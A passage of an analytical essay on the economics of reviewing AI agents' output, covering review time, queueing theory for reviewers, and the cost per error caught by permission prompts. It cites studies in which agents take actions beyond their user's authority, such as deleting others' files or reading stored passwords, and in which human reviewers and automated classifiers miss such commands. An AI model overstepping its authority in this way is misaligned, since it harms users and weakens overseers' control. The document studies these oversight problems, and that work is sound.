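M is the model's working time, R is the time an expert takes to review the result, H is the time an expert takes to do the task unaided, and w is the share of tasks on which the model's result beats the expert's. If the result is unsatisfactory, the expert does the task from scratch, so the expected time with one try is M + R + (1 − w)H. On average, H was 404 minutes, worth $361 in wages, and R was 109 minutes, worth $86. Patwardhan and colleagues applied the same formula to money, and also calculated the expected time if the expert asks the model again after each failure. As the number of tries grows, that time approaches (M + R) / w.

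| Model | Share of wins | Speed-up, model's time only | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as an expert when nobody reviews its work, but only 1.12 times as fast when review is included. Review also reduces the cost savings from 474 times to 1.18 times, or to 1.63 times with repeated tries. Using GPT-4o takes more of an expert's time than it saves.

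The expert spends almost none of the remaining time waiting for GPT-5, which took about 4.5 minutes per task. The rest is expert labor, made up of 109 minutes of reading and, on average, 246 minutes of redoing. If the expert did other work while the model ran, the speed-up on one try would rise only from 1.12 to 1.14. On tasks like these, running agents in parallel can eliminate nearly all of the waiting but hardly change how much an expert finishes in a week.

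The figures are probably too pessimistic about GPT-5. The review times come from graders seeing a task for the first time, and someone who had assigned the work would know what to look for. The formula also assumes that every result that failed to beat the human one must be redone, but the most common verdict on GPT-5's losses was "acceptable but subpar". Experts rated only about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic. If people redid only those, the speed-up on one try would be roughly 2.2. The formula is optimistic in other respects, since it assumes that reviewers catch every bad result and leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

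Lijo keeps the review fixed and varies everything else. If failed drafts took no time to fix, GPT-5's speed-up would be only 3.56, because the 109 minutes of review would remain. If the model were also infinitely fast, the speed-up would reach 3.7. Newer models have moved toward that ceiling. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 won or tied on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. If ties count as acceptable and the other times stay the same, the formula gives a speed-up of about 2.3 on one try. Further gains in quality could increase that by at most about half unless the review gets shorter. OpenAI published no GDPval result for its later GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

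Recorded times suggest a smaller gain than the formula gives for GPT-5.5. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) compared experts working alone with experts using AI on the same 220 tasks. The assisted experts spent about 23% less time on average, counting prompting, monitoring, review, correction and any waiting for the AI. That makes them about 1.3 times as fast, within the range that Patwardhan and colleagues calculated for GPT-5. Because the recorded times include waiting, they can't show how much waiting time parallel work would recover.

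Zeinali and colleagues also ran an open model, GLM 5.2, with no expert involved. On tasks where its result was judged at least as good as the assisted expert's, it finished in about 84% less time. A company that could identify those tasks in advance would have a strong reason to take the expert off them. But unless it could do so with little effort, it would have to review the results to find out which tasks they were.

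Ordinary office work done by the most recent models still needs that review. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### When a computer can do the checking

A mathematical proof is different, because a computer can check every step. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), dozens of Claude agents directed by one researcher worked largely autonomously for 11 days, writing 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 26,000 hours to read the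 result, or about 13 years of full-time work, but nobody had to read it all because Lean had already checked it.

A second run needed even less from people. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. People supplied 60 statements to prove, the definitions used in them, 47 lemmas from the earlier proof and a one-sentence sketch of the approach. They made one agent the leader and the other 999 helpers. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, so the agents didn't have to stop for permission prompts either.

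This run also counts against Hochstein's expectation that people will have to coordinate agents for the foreseeable future, because software handled the project's coordination as well as its checking. In the first attempts at the proof, the agents lost track of what others had done and stopped collaborating effectively. Anthropic solved this with a shared platform that recorded which statements were still unproved, and in the second run the agents organized themselves through an ordinary database.

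Neither model rules this out. Liang says the assumption about inspection fails for work that a machine can verify, and Catalini and colleagues count checks a machine can perform as execution, not human verification. But Liang points out that knowing whether an answer is correct doesn't tell an agent which question to answer. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, and a human proof of it already existed. A request for a new product or a business strategy leaves many more choices open, and the person making the request may not know what they want until they see the result.

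Most work is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a strategy. Osmani suggests that agents can demonstrate the routine 80% of their work with tests or screenshots and leave the other 20% to a person. If that cut a half-hour review to six minutes, a reviewer could handle 60 changes a day instead of 12 and would need 31 open tasks instead of 7 to stay busy. Even work with no right answer may allow some automatic checking. On the GDPval tasks, where experts also weighed style and layout, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Those rates are close, but because experts often disagree, agreement with one of them is a much weaker guarantee than a check in Lean.

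### The conditions for cheap delay

Where people must still do the reviewing, running agents in parallel means that delay does little harm, but only under certain conditions. One is that the tasks are independent, because an agent waiting for a review can't start a task that needs the approved result. The Fermat project deliberately designed for independence. Its first platform kept each statement and its proof in a separate file that could be checked alone, so that many agents could work without editing the same files.

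The view also requires that idle agents and waiting work cost little, which is usually true compared with people. GPT-5's result for an average GDPval task cost about 76 cents to produce, 1/474 of the expert's $361, and $86 to review. GLM 5.2's result cost about $1.92 to produce. A company can afford to leave such drafts in a queue, or even discard some unread. The capacity of the machines that agents run on is harder to expand. Martin reports that when Anthropic's team put 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to be stopped or restarted because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. An agent that keeps its working environment open for two days while it waits uses some of that capacity.

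Finally, the view holds only if nobody is waiting for a particular result. Little's law relates averages, and a reviewer who clears 12 changes a day is equally productive whether the repair for a broken payment system comes first or last, but the order matters to the company's customers. When someone is waiting for a result, each hour of delay in approving it does as much harm as it would with a single agent, however busy the other agents are.

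## The view that long waits are a product of scarce reviewers

A half-hour review can take two days to come back if a company employs few qualified reviewers and keeps them busy. On this view, long waits result from that shortage. The company saves on wages but waits longer for reviews, and it could shorten the wait by paying for more review capacity.

According to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch, but human capacity to review the resulting code has not grown to match. Begeman (2026) argues in *The optimal number of unreviewed PRs is not zero* that teams complaining about a review bottleneck have a queue, and that queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why it grew so suddenly.

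### Why a reviewer with free time still has a queue

Suppose a reviewer takes exactly 30 minutes to review each change and a change arrives every 40 minutes. The reviewer is busy 75% of the time, and no change ever waits. Real requests arrive less regularly. Two may arrive within five minutes, followed by none for two hours. The second request has to wait, even though the reviewer is idle later. A busier reviewer has less spare time to catch up, so the backlog from one cluster is often still there when the next arrives.

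The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, gives the average queue wait for a single reviewer:

W = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × S

- W is the average queue wait.
- S is the average time a review takes.
- ρ (rho) is utilization, which equals λ × S, where λ (lambda) is the average number of requests arriving per hour and S is in hours.
- c² measures how much review times vary. It is their variance divided by the square of their average.

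The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other (a Poisson process). It also assumes that ρ is below 1, because otherwise the queue never settles to a stable average length.

In the simplest case, review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, so c² is 1 and the middle term disappears. However long an exponential review has already lasted, the average time remaining is still S. A new request therefore waits an average of S for each request ahead of it, including the one under review. By Little's law, the average number ahead is λ × (W + S). The wait is then W = S × λ × (W + S), or ρ × (W + S), and solving for W gives ρ / (1 − ρ) × S. W appears on both sides because a request that waits also holds up the requests behind it, which is why waits rise so steeply near full utilization.

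If reviews average 30 minutes, the average wait is 30 minutes at 50% utilization, 2 hours at 80% and 9.5 hours at 95%. These figures count only the hours when the reviewer is on duty, so for someone who reviews six hours a day, 9.5 hours is more than one and a half working days.

Begeman's example is a team that can review ten pull requests a day. It received seven a day before adopting AI tools and nine and a half afterward. Arrivals rose by 36%, but the average time from submission to the end of review rose from a third of a day to two days, and the number of open requests rose from about 2 to 19. Begeman treats the team as a single reviewer and the figures are illustrative, but they show how a moderate increase in output could overwhelm reviewers who had been coping well.

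A simple capacity check can miss long waits. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors are expensive, treats proper review as possible only if the total time the outputs need does not exceed the time reviewers have. A reviewer who is busy 99% of the time meets that condition, but half-hour reviews would then wait an average of 49.5 hours.

Waits also depend on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly 30 minutes, c² would be 0 and each of the waits above would be half as long. If c² were 4, they would be two and a half times as long, because a new request is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one, and long reviews hold up more work. Bursts of requests also lengthen waits, and Kingman's approximation accounts for them by replacing the 1 in (1 + c²) with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. A developer who starts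 ten agents at nine o'clock and gets ten pull requests at eleven creates a queue that you wouldn't predict from the average arrival rate.

### The price of a short wait

At 50% utilization, the reviewer has nothing to review for half the day. This idle time keeps waits short, but if the company pays for it and gets no other work from it, each 30-minute review costs 60 minutes of wages. At 80% utilization each review costs 37.5 minutes of wages, and at 95% it costs 31.6.

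The table gives the cost of each level at a wage of $100 an hour and three delay cost rates. The delay cost covers the whole approval delay, including the half hour of reading.

| Utilization | Queue wait | Paid labor per task | Total cost, delay at $1 an hour | At $20 an hour | At $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | $101 | $120 | $200 |
| 80% | 2 hours | 37.5 minutes | $65 | $113 | $313 |
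| 95% | 9.5 hours | 31.6 minutes | $63 | $253 | $1,053 |

The cheapest level is 95% if an hour of delay costs $1, 80% if it costs $20 and 50% if it costs $100. If the company can choose any level, the cheapest utilization is

Best utilization = 1 / (1 + √(d / w))

where d is the delay cost rate and w is the wage. That gives 91%, 69% and 50% for the three rates. At $1 an hour, a well-run company would let requests wait an average of five hours, because reviewers who could start sooner would cost more than the waiting does.

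A long queue therefore doesn't prove that delay is expensive. If the company chose its staffing carefully, a long queue suggests that delay is cheap. Solving the formula for the cost of delay shows that a manager who deliberately keeps a $100-an-hour reviewer busy 95% of the time is treating an hour of delay as if it cost about 28 cents.

Often, however, nobody has chosen how busy reviewers should be. Begeman says that most teams plan their work as though review took no time, and their reviewers end up at 95% utilization as a result. Begeman agrees that the right queue is longer than zero and puts the best size where the cost of more capacity equals the cost of delay. That point is hard to find. According to Begeman, when Donald Reinertsen asks members of the same team what a delay to their project would cost, their answers routinely differ by a factor of 50. If one colleague says $2 an hour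 and another says $100, the formula gives a best utilization of 88% for the first estimate and 50% for the second, so the same team could look badly understaffed or generously staffed depending on which estimate the manager believed.

The labor figures also assume that the reviewer does nothing useful between reviews, which is wrong for most developers. Suppose a developer spends half their time on reviews and half writing code, and that switching from code to a review takes ten minutes. Each review then uses about 40 minutes of labor instead of 60. At a delay cost of $20 an hour, the total cost of a review is roughly $87, lower than in any row of the table. At $1 an hour, it is $68, and keeping a dedicated reviewer busy is still cheaper. A company can therefore get short waits for much less if its reviewers have other work they can easily put down.

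It can also keep reviewers busy without making urgent work wait. Begeman recommends ranking changes by the cost of delaying them divided by the time needed to clear them, rather than taking them in order of arrival. Suppose that a tenth of the requests are urgent and the reviewer, still busy 95% of the time, always takes those next. According to queueing theory, the average wait is then about 31 minutes for urgent requests and 10.5 hours for the rest. The overall average is still 9.5 hours, but if the ranking is right, most of that waiting does little harm.

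### Larger teams of reviewers

Ten reviewers sharing one queue do much better than ten with separate queues. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses the standard formula for such a pool to work out how long an agent's request to a human operator will wait:

W = P / (k × μ − λ)

Here k is the number of reviewers, μ is the number of requests each can finish in an hour, λ is the number arriving per hour, and P is the probability that a new request finds every reviewer busy. With ten reviewers, half-hour reviews and 80% utilization, P is about 0.41 and the average wait is 6 minutes. With a single reviewer at the same utilization, the average wait is 2 hours. The labor per task is the same in both cases, so pooling reviewers removes nearly all of the wait without raising the wages paid per task.

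The spare capacity that a pool needs grows more slowly than the pool does. Borst, Mandelbaum and Reiman (2000), in *Dimensioning large call centers*, worked out how many people a call center should employ if it pays both for their time and for customers' delay:

Best number of staff = R + y × √R

R is the number of people the work would fully occupy, and y rises with the cost of delay relative to the wage. If y is 1, a call center with work for 9 people needs 12 and keeps them 75% busy, while one with work for 100 needs 110 and keeps them 91% busy. Borst and colleagues found the approximation accurate to within one person over a wide range of cases. High utilization is therefore a poor sign of long waits in a large operation, and the difficult choices in the table above mostly affect small teams.

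Many code reviewers effectively work in a team of one or two. The formulas for pools assume that anyone can take the next request, as in a call center. Begeman points out that someone who owns a piece of software may clear a change in 20 minutes, while a reviewer who has never touched it takes half a day and catches fewer problems. Sending requests to whoever is free would use more labor and could lengthen the queue. A company with hundreds of engineers can therefore be short of reviewers for a particular change. It would have to train more people on that part of the code, which takes longer than hiring.

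A company that can't supply enough reviewers doesn't have to let its agents act alone. *SARC* compares the expected wait with how long an action can still be undone at little cost. If the wait is longer, the company must add operators, send them fewer requests, or forbid that type of action. When no operator can answer in time, the system must treat the request as refused. This keeps the human check in place when operators are busiest, but it turns the shortage of reviewers into unfinished work, so a company that loses a lot to refusals still has a reason to remove the check.

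### One operator, several machines

Factories faced a similar problem long before software agents. When one worker looks after several machines, two may need attention at once, leaving one idle. Industrial engineers call this machine interference. Modern Machine Shop's *Multiple Machine Operation* gives an example with two machines that each cut a part in three minutes. If the operator spends one minute cleaning and checking each part, using one operator for both machines costs about 10% less than using two. If each part needs two minutes, a single operator has four minutes of work in every three-minute cycle, and using one costs about 10% more. The machines in the example cost $30 an hour and the operator $20, so idle machines are expensive, whereas with agents the person usually costs more.

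The lecture notes *Machine-repairmen problem* give the standard model, in which machines run until they fail and then wait for one repairer. Agents that stop for review fit it well. Suppose that each agent runs for an average of 60 minutes and then needs an average of 10 minutes of review, that both times are exponential, and that an agent stays idle until its review is finished. The reviewer is idle only when all the agents are running. With n agents, the share of time when that happens is

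Idle share = (6ⁿ / n!) / (1 + 6 + 6² / 2! + … + 6ⁿ / n!)

The 6 in the formula is the running time divided by the review time. For three agents the formula gives 36/61, so the reviewer is idle 59% of the time, works the other 41%, and finishes about 2.5 tasks an hour. By Little's law, an agent's cycle then takes 73 minutes, of which 60 are running, 10 are review and 3 are waiting.

| Agents per reviewer | Utilization | Tasks finished per hour | Average queue wait | Paid labor per task |
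|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 2.5 | 3 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 6 | 74% | 4.4 | 12 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 12 | 99% | 5.9 | 51 minutes | 10 minutes |

Going from three agents to six saves more than ten minutes of paid labor per task and adds about eight minutes of waiting. If the reviewer earns $100 an hour, this pays off as long as an hour of delay costs less than about $128. Going from six to twelve saves less than four minutes of labor and adds 40 minutes of waiting, so it pays off only if an hour of delay costs less than about $9. For most companies, the best number of agents per reviewer is probably between three and twelve.

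Irregular timing adds to the waiting. If the agents and the reviewer always took their average times, seven agents would keep the reviewer fully occupied without any of them waiting. In the random model, seven agents keep the reviewer only 81% busy and still wait an average of 16 minutes. According to the lecture notes, these results depend on the average running time but not on how running times vary. Variation in review time does affect them, so a company would gain more from making reviews predictable than from making the agents' runs predictable.

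The queue in this model also limits its own growth, because an agent waiting for review can't submit anything else. The average wait is therefore under an hour even when the reviewer is busy 99% of the time. If the agents worked asynchronously, starting the next task without waiting for review, the average wait would be about 14.5 hours at the same utilization and with the same ten-minute reviews.

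Developers have a similar effect. Begeman observes that developers start another branch while they wait, and that branch joins the same queue. Meanwhile, their older changes go out of date and need another review. Developers who expect a three-day wait also combine small changes into big ones, which take longer to read. The models above leave out these effects, so they probably understate how quickly waits grow in a busy queue. Begeman adds that the process also works in reverse, so a modest cut in utilization may shorten waits by more than the formula predicts.

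Factories have saved money with this kind of calculation, in at least one case on labor. *Queueing Theory Applied to Machine Manning* describes a high-volume manufacturing plant with cost pressures and a limited supply of workers. Its managers used a queueing model to decide how many machines each person should tend and saved $575,000 in the first year, about a fifth of the plant's manpower costs. The plant still needed people to tend the machines, and queueing theory only helps a company decide how many to employ.

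### Errors that come back to the reviewer

So far the time a task needs from a person has been held fixed. AI changes that time, and *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) examines how the change affects the queue. The paper is theoretical and applies the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to invented figures rather than measurements from actual workplaces.

In the model, a team can do each task by hand or have AI draft it and then review the draft. Review misses some errors, and those that cause trouble later come back to the same team as rework. The human time for a task done with AI is therefore

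Average human time = review time + probability of a missed error × average rework

In their main example, a task takes an average of one hour by hand, and the times vary little (c² is 0.10). With AI, every draft gets a half-hour review, and 15% of drafts need fixes that take an average of 2.3 hours. The average labor per task falls to 0.85 hours but becomes less predictable, because most tasks now take half an hour and a few take several hours, which raises c² to 1.25.

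The queue gets longer, despite the saving, if

(1 + c²ₐ) / (1 + c²ₕ) > (τₕ / τₐ)² × (1 − λτₐ) / (1 − λτₕ)

where τ (tau) is the average human time per task, and the subscripts a and h stand for AI-assisted and fully human work. The team supplies one hour of attention per hour, and both versions of the workflow must be able to keep up with arrivals. The left side is the increase in variability, and the right side is the increase that the queue can absorb. A team can absorb more if AI saves a lot of time per task or if the team was close to overload, since even a small saving then relieves a lot of congestion.

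With these figures, AI lengthens the average wait when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour and shortens it when more do. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the average wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. At 0.9 tasks an hour, it is about 5 hours by hand and 3.1 hours with AI. The longer waits therefore fall on teams that were not very busy, contrary to the idea that AI will cause trouble mainly where reviewers are already overloaded.

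The harm in this example is also very small once the work is included. At 0.5 tasks an hour, waiting and working take 93 minutes on average with or without AI, because AI saves 9 minutes of work and adds 9 minutes of waiting. The total time is longer with AI only when roughly 0.48 to 0.67 tasks arrive per hour, and then by little more than a minute at most. Larger or less predictable repairs would increase the harm. The example shows that labor and queue wait can move in opposite directions, but it gives little reason to expect a large increase in total delay.

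For a team that can't keep up by hand, AI helps only if it handles enough of the work. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate the smallest share of tasks that must go through AI:

Smallest share = (λτₕ − 1) / (λ × (τₕ − τₐ))

If 1.1 tasks arrive per hour, the team in the example needs to use AI for at least 61% of them. If 1.2 arrive, using AI for all of them still takes 1.02 hours of human attention per hour, so the queue grows forever.

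### Why busy reviewers check less

Reviewers can also protect the queue by reading less. In a second part of the model, a reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the probability π (pi) that it contains an error, and decides how long to read it. Reading catches errors at a rate κ (kappa), and a missed error costs K. Each hour of reading also costs θ (theta), because other tasks wait longer. The reviewer does best to check a draft only if

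π > θ / (κ × K)

and, above that threshold, to spend

Review time = (1 / κ) × ln(κ × K × π / θ)

The logarithm is the same as in Lijo's formula for when to stop checking, but here the threshold depends on congestion. As θ rises, more drafts go through unread, and the reviewer spends less time on the rest.

Bartolucci and Vivo illustrate this with a team whose drafts become riskier while the number arriving stays the same. Risky drafts need more reading and cause more rework, so the queue lengthens and θ roughly triples. The threshold rises from an 11% probability of error to 33%. For a draft with a 50% chance of containing an error, the best reading time under the formulas falls from about 46 minutes to 13. The team gives each draft less scrutiny just as more drafts need it, even though no one has been lazy or careless.

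That outcome depends on how θ responds to the load. In the model, θ is the cost of an hour's waiting multiplied by the additional waiting that a little more review would cause. Busier teams have a higher θ only if that additional waiting keeps rising with the load after reviewers have adjusted how much they read. The paper calls this plausible but "not automatic", because cutting review saves time now but lets through errors that take time later. It also assumes that a review can be any length. A company that requires a full checklist for every change has officially ruled out shorter reviews, and would see a longer queue instead.

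θ does not depend on the reviewer's wage. If delay did no harm, θ would be zero, and reviewers would have no reason to hurry as long as they had enough hours to keep up. In this model, then, scarce reviewers check less thoroughly because delay is harmful. A company could restore some of the checking by adding reviewers or by making late approvals less harmful, for example by giving its agents more tasks that don't depend on each other.

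Evidence from patent offices supports part of this, because it links less time per application to weaker review. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. But a promotion rule cut the examiners' time, so the research doesn't show whether reviewers with a long queue will choose to spend less time on each item.

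*Agentic Code Review*, by Osmani, reports March 2026 figures from Faros AI, a vendor that tracked 22,000 software developers. As their teams went from low to high use of AI, the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Osmani says this happened because reviewers couldn't keep up, and that nobody decided to stop reviewing. That may be right, but the developers also merged considerably more changes in total, so the share that skipped review may have risen much less or not at all. Some teams may also have decided that small changes no longer needed a reviewer. The figure is consistent with the model but doesn't show that congestion was the cause.

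### Waits without a shortage

In all these models, a reviewer who isn't busy with one request starts on the next immediately, but people who oversee agents are often doing something else. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available in any given period with probability a. A question then waits an average of 1/a periods for an answer, even with no other question ahead of it. If a manager checks on the agents during one 15-minute period in four, on average, an agent with a single question waits about an hour. The manager may spend a minute a day on such questions, and with utilization that low, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula would predict almost no wait.

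A second manager who checked in as often as the first, at independent times, would cut the average wait to about 34 minutes. The company could therefore treat the delay as a shortage and hire someone. A notification that brought the first manager over sooner might help more, but it would interrupt them. Wang and colleagues' model applies separate penalties for each period that a task is unfinished, each time an agent interrupts the person, and the time the person spends answering.

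The agents can also shorten the wait by asking earlier. If an agent asks when it still has an hour of other work, the manager will often answer before that work is done. With the same 15-minute periods, the question then delays the task by an average of 19 minutes instead of an hour. The agent can also keep searching its records for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy that coordinated these decisions across agents cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask. The number of people was the same throughout, so the saving came entirely from better use of one person's attention.

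A person can be present and still not know which agent needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated one operator controlling several independent drones. Counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator reduced the number one person could control by up to 67%. Most of that waiting happened because operators lost track of the situation, though queues and the time needed to reorient added to it. The reduction was still 36% in a highly automated system that called on the operator only for exceptions. Giving each operator fewer drones would probably shorten these waits, as it would shorten a queue, but a display that made the drone in trouble easier to notice might also help without requiring another operator.

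## The view that checks are dropped because they catch too little

A company with quick, affordable reviewers could still drop them if they almost never found anything wrong. On this view, delay and labor explain little until someone divides them by what the check catches:

Cost per error caught = cost of one check / (error rate × detection rate)

The cost of stopping one error depends on the labor and delay of each check, the share of requests that contain an error, and the share of those errors that the reviewer stops. At $100 an hour, a half-hour review that finds a bug every second time costs $100 in labor per bug. A ten-second approval costs 28 cents, but if it stops one error in every 100,000 requests, the labor cost is about $28,000 per error stopped.

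### What the testers approved

The largest experiment on permission prompts appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated reviewer would replace most prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

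The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer, a classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Those 6 were about 5% of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If testers behaved the same way as a second check after the classifier, adding them would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. A company that already runs the classifier would therefore gain only 6 blocked commands from human review, even though testers blocked 143 in total.

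The testers were not working on their own code and lost nothing by approving a bad command. People guarding their own files might read more closely, though months of harmless prompts might make them careless. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly be due to a change in who was still answering, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product, and it doesn't say how many safe commands the testers or the classifier stopped in this experiment. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of its employees' ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

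The 89% also applies only to clearly dangerous commands. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated reviewers in three coding products on jobs such as deleting old files or cleaning up branches. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority, and Claude Code's approved 13 of 24. Most of these actions broke unwritten rules, such as "delete only the user's own files." When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the reviewers approved only 8% to 26% of the actions that broke them. A user who knows whose files they meant could stop such an action without a written rule. People may therefore be more useful against these errors than the tester experiment suggests, although Yang and colleagues didn't test human reviewers.

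Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use, and it suspects that many click through by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because a perfectly attentive user who rejected only dangerous commands would approve 99.99% of commands if one in 10,000 were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they scrutinize some requests.

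Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison covers people's own projects, which the experiment couldn't, but users chose which mode to use. If they kept manual approval for riskier work, the gap would overstate how much worse human checking is.

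### About $20,000 for each dangerous command

Suppose that a prompt takes 10 seconds, the user's time costs $100 an hour, and one command in 10,000 is dangerous. The last figure is an assumption, but 10 seconds is realistic, at least for simple requests. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people each approved or denied 18 actions by an assistant, taking an average of 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per prompt.

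Answering 10,000 prompts then takes about 28 hours and costs $2,778. Those prompts include one dangerous command, which the user has a 13.6% chance of stopping, so each dangerous command stopped costs $2,778 / 0.136, or about $20,000, in labor. The table shows this figure for different error rates and three detection rates: 5% for testers late in a session, 13.6% for all testers, and 60% for the people in Yan's study.

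| Dangerous commands | 5% detected | 13.6% detected | 60% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $560 | $200 | $46 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,600 | $2,000 | $460 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $56,000 | $20,000 | $4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $560,000 | $200,000 | $46,000 |

The check pays for itself if the average dangerous command would do more harm than the figure in the table. If such a command would only overwrite a scratch file, none of these prompts is likely to be worth answering. If it would delete a production database at a cost of $1 million, and one command in 10,000 is dangerous, the check saves the company about $49 for every dollar of labor, even though the user misses more than 86% of the dangerous commands. A low detection rate alone therefore doesn't justify removing a check.

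The table leaves out the cost of waiting. If each prompt also delays the work by an average of one minute, and delay costs $60 an hour, the cost per dangerous command stopped rises from about $20,000 to $94,000, most of it from delay. The table also leaves out the benefit of rejecting commands that are safe but unhelpful. Users reject 3% of prompts, or 300 in every 10,000, and hardly any of those can be dangerous if the assumed rate is right. Each rejection costs about $9 of labor, which could be worth paying if it usually stops the agent from taking a wrong approach.

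Unlike the delay and labor views, this view predicts that a check may be dropped even when wages, waiting times and the user's attention haven't changed. If a better agent attempts dangerous commands a tenth as often, stopping each one costs ten times as much. The cost per catch also rises when another safeguard stops some of the commands first. With the classifier already in place, a human reviewer catches 6 more of every 1,053 dangerous commands, at about $490,000 per extra catch. A company could reasonably refuse to pay that even if it was right to pay $20,000 per catch before it had the classifier.

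### Rare dangers and tired reviewers

People catch a much larger share of dangerous actions when they see them often. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They had no software background, but the prompts described each action in plain language. About 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for the call, while only 21% let it announce the trip publicly. Excluding the airport call, they blocked about 68% of the actions that went beyond the request. Some of the actions counted as missed errors were probably help that people were happy to accept.

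*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two thirds of them. Players missed 12% of the plainly destructive commands but 35% of the commands that went outside the task, such as reading stored passwords. The threat that players approved most often used a script with a routine-looking name, and 65% approved it even though the game's log showed what the script would do.

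Catching more threats also meant blocking more safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Dangerous commands are rare in real work. If one in 10,000 were dangerous, a user who blocked a fifth of the safe ones would reject about 2,000 safe commands for each dangerous one. If each rejection wasted a minute, the rejections would cost $3,300, more than the $2,778 spent answering the prompts.

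The game and Yan's study differ from the tester experiment in too many ways to prove that rarity explains the gap. For instance, players knew they were looking for threats, while Anthropic's testers did not. But if people look less carefully when danger is rare, a safer agent requires more review for each error caught, both because it makes fewer errors and because people notice a smaller share of them.

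Tiredness may lower it further. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a guard that scores an agent's actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to a person. No people took part. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of requests and then gets worse with each one:

Reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × requests beyond capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half of them at the 50th and a fifth from the 65th onward. The guard lets dangerous actions through if it sends the reviewer too few, but if it sends too many, the reviewer is worn out when a dangerous one arrives. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, the safest share to send was 64% for a capacity of 10 or 25 and 72% for a capacity of 50. With a capacity of 25, 42% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard sent 64%, compared with 57% when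 the reviewer saw everything.

Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue. The paper shows that extra checks can make a system less safe if people tire this way, but it doesn't show that they do or how quickly. The tester experiment supports a decline but not the perfect start, because people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Keeping every session short would raise detection to 17% at best and lower the cost per dangerous command stopped to about $16,000. In Yan's study, a second group saw only 10 prompts because a model had already approved eight harmless actions. This group was no better at refusing bad actions, approving 46% of them compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. With so few prompts, neither group had much time to get tired.

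### Silent defects in finished code

A longer check can take much less time per error caught than a ten-second prompt. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which the supplied tests did not catch. The participants knew those tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

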